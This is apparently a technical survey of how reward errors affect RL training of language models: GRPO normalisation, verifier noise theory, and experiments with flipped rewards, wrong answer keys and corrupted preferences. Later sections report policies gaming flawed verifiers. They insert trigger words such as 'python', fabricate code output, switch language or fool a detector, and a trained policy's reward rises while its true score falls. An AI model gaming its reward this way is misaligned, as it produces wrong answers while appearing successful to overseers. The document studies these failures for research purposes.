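High reward variance can speed up learning, but only the variance from real differences between responses helps. If a scorer's errors are independent of the true rewards, the observed variance is the true reward variance plus the error variance. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt. On a prompt where the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the observed variance is $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$, and 10% of it comes from real differences. On a prompt where the true standard deviation is 0.6, the observed variance is $0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45$, and 80% of it comes from real differences.

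For a right-or-wrong reward, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the corresponding split. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r) = J^2 p(1-p) + p\,\delta_{FN}(1-\delta_{FN}) + (1-p)\,\delta_{FP}(1-\delta_{FP})$$

The first term is signal and the other two are error. On the prompt in the worked example, the observed variance rises as the verifier gets worse, while the signal falls. The clean variance is 0.09. With 20% flips, the observed variance is 0.192, of which 0.032, or 17%, is signal. With 40% flips, the observed variance is 0.244, and only 1.5% of it is signal.

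Reward variance includes both signal and scoring error, so a method that picks prompts by their reward variance, such as the one in *RAGEN-2*, may favour the prompts with the least reliable scores. A developer cannot separate signal from error using one set of scores. If the errors change with every scoring, the developer can score each response twice and use the covariance between the two sets of scores to estimate the variance of the signal alone.

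The same problem weakens a theorem in *RAGEN-2* about the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, meaning the length of the true gradient divided by the typical error of its estimate. With $G$ rollouts, the theorem limits this ratio to

$$\sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}}{\tau}$$

where $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ is the observed reward variance. Because $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ includes the error variance $\tau^2$, the limit never drops below $\sqrt{G}$, even for a prompt whose scores are pure noise and whose true ratio is zero. The same proof also works with only the signal part of the variance in the numerator. That version does fall to zero when the signal does, but a developer can't calculate it from the scores alone.

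### Group normalisation gives noisy prompts more weight

GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its observed rewards. For the two prompts above, it divides by 0.32 and 0.67, so both end up with advantages of the same overall size.

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true rewards | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of error | 0.3 | 0.3 |
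| Signal's share of observed variance | 10% | 80% |
| Signal after normalisation (standard deviation) | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Error after normalisation (standard deviation) | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Normalisation raises the weak prompt's share of the error variance from 50% to 82%, and lowers signal's share of the two prompts' combined advantage variance from 67% to 45%. Each prompt's own update is as reliable as before, but the less reliable one now has more weight in the batch.

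*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to make recommendations, shows that if the rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts differ at all, the squared advantages sum to $G-1$. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight have the same reward and the eighth is slightly higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, whether the gap is a full point or a thousandth of a point. If the gap came from reward error, the update pushes the policy towards an arbitrary response as strongly as if the gap were real. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead avoids this, because each prompt's weight then stays proportional to its share of the reward variance.

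*RAGEN-2* derives a lower limit on the noise in the normalised gradient. With $K$ rollouts,

$$\mathbb{E}\big\|\hat g_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}\big\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\;\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$$

The paper describes this as noise that grows in inverse proportion to reward variance, which is right for prompts with the same amount of error. But $\tau^2/\mathrm{RV}(x)$ is the error's share of the observed variance, so it cannot exceed 1. It is 0.9 and 0.2 for the two prompts. Normalisation can make a prompt with no signal count as much as any other, but the bound doesn't imply unlimited amplification.

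Prompts on which every rollout fails are especially vulnerable to reward errors. In the worked example, 43% of groups of eight contain no good response. With clean rewards, these groups contribute nothing to the update. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, 83% of these groups contain at least one false positive, and the update makes the accepted wrong answer more likely. Over many groups, these updates favour no particular wrong answer, so they cancel on average, but each one adds noise.

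Reward differences within a group can also arise without a verifier error. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and receive a small extra reward for their predictions. When all the rollouts in a group fail, the extra reward supplies all of the variance, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales its small differences up to full size. In these experiments, removing only the division changed the outcome from catastrophic to benign. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without the division when training on a learned reward, but little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

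For flipped rewards, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, calculate how much the average gradient shrinks under GRPO. The factor is

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the clean and observed rewards. By the variance split above, $\alpha$ is also the square root of the signal's share of the observed variance. In the worked example it is 0.41 with 20% flips and 0.12 with 40%, compared with $J$ values of 0.6 and 0.2. Depending on the prompt and the type of error, $\alpha$ can be smaller or larger than $J$, but it never exceeds 1.

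Flips also reduce the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard and easy prompts, because they keep the observed standard deviation well above zero. With clean rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives a factor of 10 at a success rate of 1% and 2 at 50%. With 20% flips, the combined factor from $J$ and this division is 1.5 at 1% and 1.2 at 50%.

### The case that noise changes only the speed

A gradient that shrinks but keeps its direction suggests that training should reach the same place more slowly. Rad and colleagues turn this idea into a theory of GRPO with a noisy verifier. They treat a prompt as a choice between a right and a wrong response and follow the average update in very small steps. If $w$ is the probability of a wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

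$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2, \qquad \sigma(w) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \quad q = 1-\delta_{FN} - Jw$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. The factor $J/\sigma(w)$ is the average gap between the normalised rewards of right and wrong answers. One factor of $w(1-w)$ comes from the gradient with respect to the logit, and the other from converting the change in the logit back into a change in probability.

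Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy gives both kinds of answer, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction:

- If $J > 0$, wrong answers become steadily rarer and $w$ approaches 0.
- If $J = 0$, the average update is zero.
- If $J < 0$, wrong answers become more common and $w$ approaches 1.

The policy can move even when the average update is zero. *RAGEN-2* includes the standard random-walk calculation, which shows that after $T$ independent updates with zero mean and variance $v$, the expected squared distance from the starting parameters is $\eta^2 T v$. An individual run at $J = 0$ can therefore end up far from where it started.

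The equation has no resting point between 0 and 1 unless $J = 0$, so every positive value of $J$ leads to the same final accuracy. The paper sums this up as "rate, not fate" and describes noise as a rescaling of time, so training at $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

That description is too simple because $\sigma(w)$ also depends on the noise, by an amount that changes during training. The next table gives solutions to the equation for a policy that starts with 10% accuracy, with times in units of $1/\eta$ updates.

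| Accuracy reached | Clean rewards | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 10.4 | 33 |
| 90% | 10.7 | 20.7 | 66 |
| 99% | 25 | 86 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 691 | 2,515 |

If noise only rescaled time by $1/J$, the slowdown would be 1.7 times with 20% flips and 5 times with 40%. The equation gives slowdowns of about 1.9 and 6.2 times for reaching 90% accuracy, and 10 and 37 times for reaching 99.9%. Rad and colleagues show in the same paper that the error falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier, but only $1/t$ if the verifier ever rejects right answers. When nearly all answers are right, GRPO with clean rewards divides by a very small standard deviation, which magnifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep the standard deviation from getting that small.

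The type of error also matters, even at the same $J$. False positives alone preserve the faster $1/t^2$ decline, so in the long run they should do less harm than false negatives. Early in training, the equation predicts the opposite. At 13% accuracy and $J = 0.3$, progress is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives, because a verifier that rarely accepts anything gives rewards a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the update larger. The two speeds are equal at 50% accuracy. In the paper's experiment, which started at about 13% accuracy, false negatives did less harm. The paper links this result to the long-run rates, but those rates imply that false positives should do less harm. The early-training prediction fits the result better.

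The equation also leaves out sampling noise, because it tracks only the average update. In the worked example, a $J$ of 0.2 means that an equally reliable gradient needs 10 times as many rollouts. A developer who increases compute in proportion to $1/J$ would budget for only 5 times as many.

With several right and wrong responses, the speed is multiplied by $\sum_i y_i^2 + \sum_j z_j^2$, where $y_i$ is the share of response $i$ among the right responses and $z_j$ is the share of response $j$ among the wrong ones. Progress is slower when the policy spreads its wrong answers over many possibilities, because each update pushes down only the few it has sampled. If $J$ is positive, the right answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other right answers. The sign of $J$ has the same effect as it does with one right and one wrong response.

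### Why a KL penalty changes the end point

El Mansouri and colleagues reach a conclusion that sounds like the reverse: noise leaves the policy at a strictly worse end point, however long training lasts. Their analysis includes a KL penalty of fixed strength $\beta$, and treats each GRPO update as an exact solution of the penalised problem. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the final success probability $p^*$ satisfies

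$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(p^*)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the success probability of the starting model. The last term is the push from the reward. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, and training settles where the two balance. Noise weakens the push but not the pull, so the balance point is closer to the start. As long as $J$ is positive, the policy still ends up better than it began.

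How much worse it gets depends heavily on $\beta$. This table shows the results of repeating the update, starting from a model that succeeds 10% of the time, until the success rate settles.

| Penalty strength | Clean rewards | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 45% | 28% | 14% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

With the weaker penalty, flipping 20% of the rewards makes almost no difference to the end point, although it still slows training.

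The relationship is simpler if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. It then maximises $J$ times the true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which gives the same best policy as clean rewards with a penalty of $\beta/J$. A verifier with $J = 0.5$ is therefore equivalent to a perfect one with twice the penalty. A developer who knows $J$ could recover the policy that clean rewards would give by multiplying $\beta$ by $J$.

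The two theories do not really conflict, because the worse end point is a result about training with a penalty, which Rad and colleagues set to zero for their main result, "rate, not fate", and in their experiments. When they add the penalty, they also find a single stable end point between 0 and 1 that depends on $J$ and moves towards perfect accuracy as $\beta$ shrinks.

Training length also matters in practice, because runs with clean and noisy rewards would reach the same end point only with unlimited training. According to the equation without a penalty, the number of updates that brings a policy to 99% accuracy with clean rewards brings it to about 93% with 20% flips and 32% with 40%. The finished models would therefore differ in accuracy, even though the theory attributes the difference entirely to speed. Gupta and Joshi name the KL penalty, the fixed training budget and PPO-style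 clipping as reasons why studies disagree about random noise. The noise-corrected GRPO experiments mostly left out clipping. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, clipping has no effect when steps are small enough, so it cannot explain a difference there, but real training steps may be larger.

### When one value of J is not enough

Both theories assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, and an average $J$ can hide large violations of this assumption. Suppose a verifier rejects every right answer on a fifth of the prompts, perhaps because the answer key uses an unusual format, and makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its $J$ averages 0.8. The policy learns four fifths of the prompts at full speed and gets no signal from the rest, where every reward is zero, whereas a $J$ of 0.8 on every prompt would slow learning a little on all of them. El Mansouri and colleagues allow error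 rates to differ between prompts, but their theory requires $J$ to be positive on each one.

Real verifiers make clustered mistakes. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier's failures on eight rollouts of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although prompt difficulty may explain some of this correlation.

Errors that depend on the content of a response can not only block learning but also teach the policy to give wrong answers. Suppose the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. The policy gives a right answer 5% of the time, a wrong answer with the phrase 10% of the time, and other wrong answers 85% of the time. The false positive rate is $10/95$, or about 11%, so $J$ is 0.89, and the theory predicts nearly normal learning. But the right answer and the wrong answer with the phrase both receive a reward of 1. In a tabular policy, the more common of the two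 gains probability faster, so the policy ends up giving the wrong answer with the phrase almost every time. By then nearly all of its wrong answers contain the phrase, and $J$ has fallen close to zero.

In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that systematic false positives could stall training or ruin the policy even when they were rare at the start. Measuring $J$ before training would have given no warning of these failures. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of such errors under GRPO as the largest gap in the field.

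## What experiments with corrupted rewards found

Most controlled experiments on reward errors use code or mathematics, because a program can check the answers almost perfectly. Researchers can corrupt the rewards by a known amount during training and then evaluate the trained policy with the original checker. Open-ended writing has no such checker, so studies of learned reward models usually treat a large reward model's scores as the ground truth.

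Some findings carry over to learned rewards because the update uses only the scores, so a wrong score has the same effect whether it came from a faulty unit test or a reward model. The error rates that training can tolerate are less likely to carry over. Many of the code and mathematics experiments corrupt rewards at random and redraw the errors each time the policy returns to a problem, whereas a reward model repeats its mistakes and makes similar ones on similar text.

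### Errors redrawn at every visit

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. In the main experiment, each prompt had a fixed probability of having every test result flipped for all 16 of its rollouts. When this happened, a program that passed every test scored 0 and one that failed every test scored 1. They then ran the real tests on the policy's answers to 90 other problems, where it had scored 0.487 before training.

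| Groups flipped | Runs | Score late in training | Change from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stayed below one point at every rate tested up to 20%, but the interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training runs, and a different set of 90 problems could give different results.

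The training set has only 374 problems, so 260 steps of 48 problems each cover every problem about 33 times. At a flip rate of 20%, only six or seven of those visits have reversed rewards, and the correct rewards from the other visits outweigh them.

Responses without a code block received a reward of −0.25 at every noise level, so this part of the reward was never corrupted. Early in training, many responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit.

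With 40% flips, the policy became less reliable but could still solve the problems. In a smaller set of runs, the share of problems solved on one attempt fell from 81% to 76%, while the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89%. On graduate-level science questions, scores were almost the same with clean rewards (0.600) and 30% flips (0.603), but a difference would have been hard to detect because each setting had only one run and the model scored 0.540 before training.

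### Why flipping a whole group did less harm

The team also tried three finer kinds of corruption at a 10% rate. The table gives final scores, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What the corruption flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests, for one rollout | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
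| One test, for one rollout | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

GRPO compares rollouts only with others in the same group. Flipping a whole group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. With flip probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, or 80% of it when $p$ is 10%.

Flipping the rewards of single rollouts can create reward differences between programs that are all correct. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, a whole-group flip gives them all 0, and the update is still zero, as it should be. With independent flips of single rollouts, 81% of such groups would contain at least one correct program marked as a failure, making the update nonzero. All-correct groups become common as the policy improves, making up 44% of groups at a success rate of 95%.

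The average gradient also shrinks more. With right-or-wrong rewards and a 90% success rate, flipping the reward on 10% of individual rollouts reduces GRPO's average gradient to 62% of its clean size. At a 98% success rate, it falls to 35%.

Flipping one test's result for the whole group has an even smaller effect if most programs pass all three tests or none. Rewards of 1 and 0 become ⅔ and ⅓, and normalisation restores the original advantages. The advantages reverse only if at least two of the three tests flip, which happens 2.8% of the time.

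Flipping all of a group's rewards together can do more harm than flipping rewards independently. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, 16 independent errors partly cancel, but an error shared by the whole group does not. Most settings were run only once or twice, so the algebra is better evidence than the measured ranking.

### Training on either side of J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that Youden's index $J$ separates learning from unlearning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the result of each rollout independently. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs after 1,410 steps, or two passes over the data.

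| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The policy improved clearly when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was slightly negative. The experiment stopped after two passes, so it does not show that noisy runs would eventually match clean ones.

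The noise looks more harmful here than on MBPP. At $J = 0.7$, the policy achieved only 73% of the clean gain, whereas on MBPP, 20% whole-group flips ($J = 0.6$) barely reduced the gain. Training length probably explains much of this difference. The MBPP policies saw each problem about 33 times, and clean training had levelled off, so slower runs had time to catch up.

The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was far faster than the team's equation for the average update predicts. For a single prompt with 12.8% accuracy, the equation implies a fall to 0.16% should take about 2,000 times as long as the rise to 20.8% with clean rewards. In the experiments, both took at most 1,410 steps. One possible cause is that the equation treats prompts separately, while in a real policy, damage on one prompt can spread to others. Rad and colleagues suggest another cause: a failing policy may write longer responses, and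 the training software gives zero to any response that exceeds the length limit, which pushes $J$ down further.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, but their results cannot show which type of error does more harm. Because they applied each type of error to a whole group, swapping the two rates gives the same distribution of advantages.

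### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer in the answer key gives the same wrong reward every time the policy returns to the problem. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that such errors did little harm to one model's training. Rewarding correct answers raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 29.1 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1. The gain was 21.4 points with random rewards and 13.8 with a reward for putting any answer in a box.

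In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the result for incorrect answers. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, and 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In others, the checker had rejected a correct answer because it was in a different format. They removed 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

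Training on this cleaned set gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on correct answers, and scores on competition problems were 8.5 to 10 points lower. The resulting policy did no better than one rewarded only for format. It slightly outperformed the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but did up to 6.1% worse with several.

The wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the policy already tended to give them. Its average training reward was 149% higher when it was rewarded for matching wrong answers than for matching correct ones, and its output became less varied. An answer key with mistakes unrelated to the model's own might leave less for training to reinforce.

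Performance fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, by about 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. When half were wrong, GRPO variants designed to handle noise or improve stability still finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

These percentages are not comparable with flip rates, because a wrong key rejects the right answer but accepts only one wrong answer, while a flip accepts any wrong answer. Flipping half of all rewards makes $J$ zero. If half the keys are wrong and a fifth of the wrong answers match them, the verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so $J$ averages 0.4. This is one reason training still worked with 50% wrong keys but not with 50% flips.

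Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of real annotation errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Training on the original data resulted in 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a separately corrected test set. Each run made ten passes over the examples, but the errors were the same on every pass, so repetition could not average them out.

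### Why random rewards seemed to work

Training on Zhu and Kang's random answers left accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. This is compatible with the 21.4-point gain from random rewards because the two kinds of corruption differ. Coin-flip rewards go to right and wrong answers equally often, but when the answer key contains a random number, the right answer is almost always marked wrong and an arbitrary wrong answer is occasionally rewarded.

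With coin-flip rewards, the ordinary policy gradient averages zero, so it can't explain the gain. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which can amplify behaviors learned in pretraining. In a common version of the rule, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20% and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can never rise by 20%, which would take it above 100%, so the rule blocks only some of the decreases, and such tokens become even more likely on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is.

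If the model's habits happen to suit the benchmark, amplifying them raises its score. This fits the finding that Olmo2-7B, a model from another family, improved when rewarded for correct answers but not when rewarded at random.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that the gain came from benchmark problems that had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing how training on spurious rewards activates memorised answers inside the network. Under either explanation, the gain comes from something the model had already learned, so it is not evidence that a policy can learn a new skill from uninformative rewards.

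### Errors that a policy can learn

A persistent verifier error does more damage if the policy can learn to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues compared several kinds of verifier error by training OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add decimal numbers. Training with uncorrupted rewards raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Each training problem appeared only once, so the policy could not memorise wrong answers to individual problems, but it could learn a pattern that the verifier always misjudged.

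| Error in the verifier | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

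The policy can learn to avoid responses that the verifier wrongly rejects. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Wrongly accepted responses have the opposite effect, because the policy learns to produce more of them. A verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all rollouts in a group then had the same reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from, and more rollouts would not have helped.

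The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from the behaviour that accompanies each word. The policy added "Certainly" and otherwise solved the problem as before, but with "python" it wrote code that it could not run and invented the output.

Before training, the team calculated the average true advantage of responses containing a given phrase. Rewarding a common phrase usually led to collapse if this average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear because correct rewards discouraged them.

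Fewer verifier errors did not always lead to a better policy. When the team halved the range of accepted approximate answers, by allowing only those above or only those below the right one, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse. The one-sided range probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Plesner and colleagues replaced MBPP's unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652. The clean-reward score is an average of four runs, while each judge's scores come from a single run. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one accepted failing results more often.

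Even with 40% whole-group flips, the policy reached an average peak of 0.817. The judges always chose the most likely next word, so their mistakes were largely repeatable. With the smaller judge, the reward rose while the true score fell, which suggests reward hacking. But the rewards came from training problems and the true scores from validation problems, so the curves do not prove it.

### Corrupted preference labels

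In RLHF, even random label errors become persistent once a reward model has learned from them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on ordinary human preferences and another after flipping 30% of the labels. They then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model. The win rate was 74.3% for the policy trained with the ordinary labels and 48.7% for the other.

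A separate reward model, used as a proxy for human judgement, scored both policies throughout training. With the corrupted reward model, this score fell late in training, and the policy moved further from its starting point. The random flips in the code experiments did not cause a late decline at moderate rates.

Much of this damage may not show up in a reward model's accuracy. In a related test by Zhang and colleagues, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons only from 68.1% to 66.5%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 60.0%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, although the predicted preferences moved towards 50%, which means the gaps between scores had shrunk.

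Ordinary preference data may contain enough wrong labels to make the trained policy worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the half of the comparisons that were easiest to fit. In a helpfulness evaluation, the resulting policy won 41% of the time and lost 22%, while a policy based on all the data won 32% and lost 25%. The easy half probably contains fewer wrong labels, but it also leaves out genuinely difficult comparisons, so the gain cannot be attributed to having fewer wrong labels alone.

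*RLTHF* (2025) tried to correct the labels instead. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It reversed the labels that a model disagreed with, 25% of them in a dialogue dataset and 20% in a summarisation dataset, which improved the policy's win rate on both.

Estimates of how much label errors hurt DPO vary. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, randomly flipping 20% of labels reduced DPO's helpfulness score only from 86.0% to 83.5%, counting ties as half a win. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports rapid drops as the flip rate rises, but its flips were more likely on some examples than on others, which may explain the difference.

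### How long a learned reward stays useful

The classic measurements of reward hacking come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As they optimised a policy against a smaller model, the true reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward followed

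$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score, and the second is for PPO. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

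In the PPO formula, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run that reaches its best true reward after 1,000 steps would lose the whole gain by about step 2,700. Rollouts after the peak use compute and make the policy worse.

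In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random labelling mistakes cannot explain the decline, because the labels always favoured the response with the higher true reward. The errors came from training smaller models on limited data. Independent, normally distributed errors in the scores would not cause a decline either if the true rewards are also normally distributed. In that case, the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by the true reward's share of the variance in the scores, so the expected true reward still rises whenever the measured reward does. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves towards unfamiliar text.

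DPO and similar methods have the same problem even though they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits these methods' win rates.

The 2022 study found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is at most

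$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm. If $p$ is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit from the data by only 45%. With 300,000 comparisons, a KL budget above about 8.7 cannot raise the limit further.

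To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its preferences. They chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt and recorded the highest true reward reached. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The test therefore barely distinguishes the two curves, but it rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root.

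The curve still fitted well when 33.6% of the labels were wrong and stayed wrong throughout training. The team fitted a new slope and starting level to the noisy results, so the good fit does not mean that the errors had no effect. The errors were also mild, because they came from the Bradley–Terry formula and so fell mostly on pairs with similar true rewards. All the tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave open whether the same rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

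## Getting more signal from the same rollouts

A developer with a fixed number of rollouts can choose which prompts to learn from, give some prompts more rollouts than others, reduce noise in the rewards, or move the policy less where the rewards are uncertain. Most tests of the first two methods use rewards from a checker that is nearly always right. When rewards are less reliable, both methods can favour the prompts with the largest reward errors.

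### Dropping prompts whose rewards are all equal

DAPO, the refined version of GRPO, drops groups in which every rollout has the same reward, since their advantages are all zero, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. With eight rollouts per prompt and a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups contain no success, so filling the batch takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts as it would if no groups were dropped. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 13 times as many.

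Dropping the groups whose reward gradient is zero adds no information by itself, and new information comes only from the rollouts that replace them. Dropping them removes zeros from the average, which makes the reward gradient larger without changing its direction. It also stops any KL penalty from acting on those prompts.

A comparison in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* supports this. It includes GRESO, which skips prompts whose responses kept getting equal rewards earlier in training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

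| Model | GRPO | GRESO, same rollouts | GRESO, about twice the rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.5% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.6% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 42.9% | 41.8% | 43.1% |

With the same number of rollouts, GRESO did worse than ordinary GRPO on three of the four models. It did better on all four only with about twice as many rollouts.

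The rule also rarely applies to a learned reward model, which almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score. A developer then has to choose a threshold below which the variance is too small.

### Keeping prompts with high reward variance

*RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and trains only on those at the top of the list. To motivate this, it sorts prompts into six equal-sized buckets by reward variance. In each bucket, it measures the part of the gradient that comes from the rewards and the part that comes from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. The reward part grows with each bucket from lowest variance to highest, while the other part is about the same size in all six.

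On prompts with low reward variance, the penalty and the bonus therefore make up a larger share of the update, though neither depends on how well the agent did. The team argues that this leads to "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning still varies between rollouts but no longer depends on the problem.

The paper shows these measurements only as a graph, and its descriptions of the lowest bucket conflict. The reward gradient there nearly vanishes according to the main text, but remains substantial with almost no useful signal according to the graph's caption. PPO can produce such a gradient because rollouts with equal rewards still get nonzero advantages if the critic's prediction is wrong. GRPO can too, because it scales tiny reward differences up to full size.

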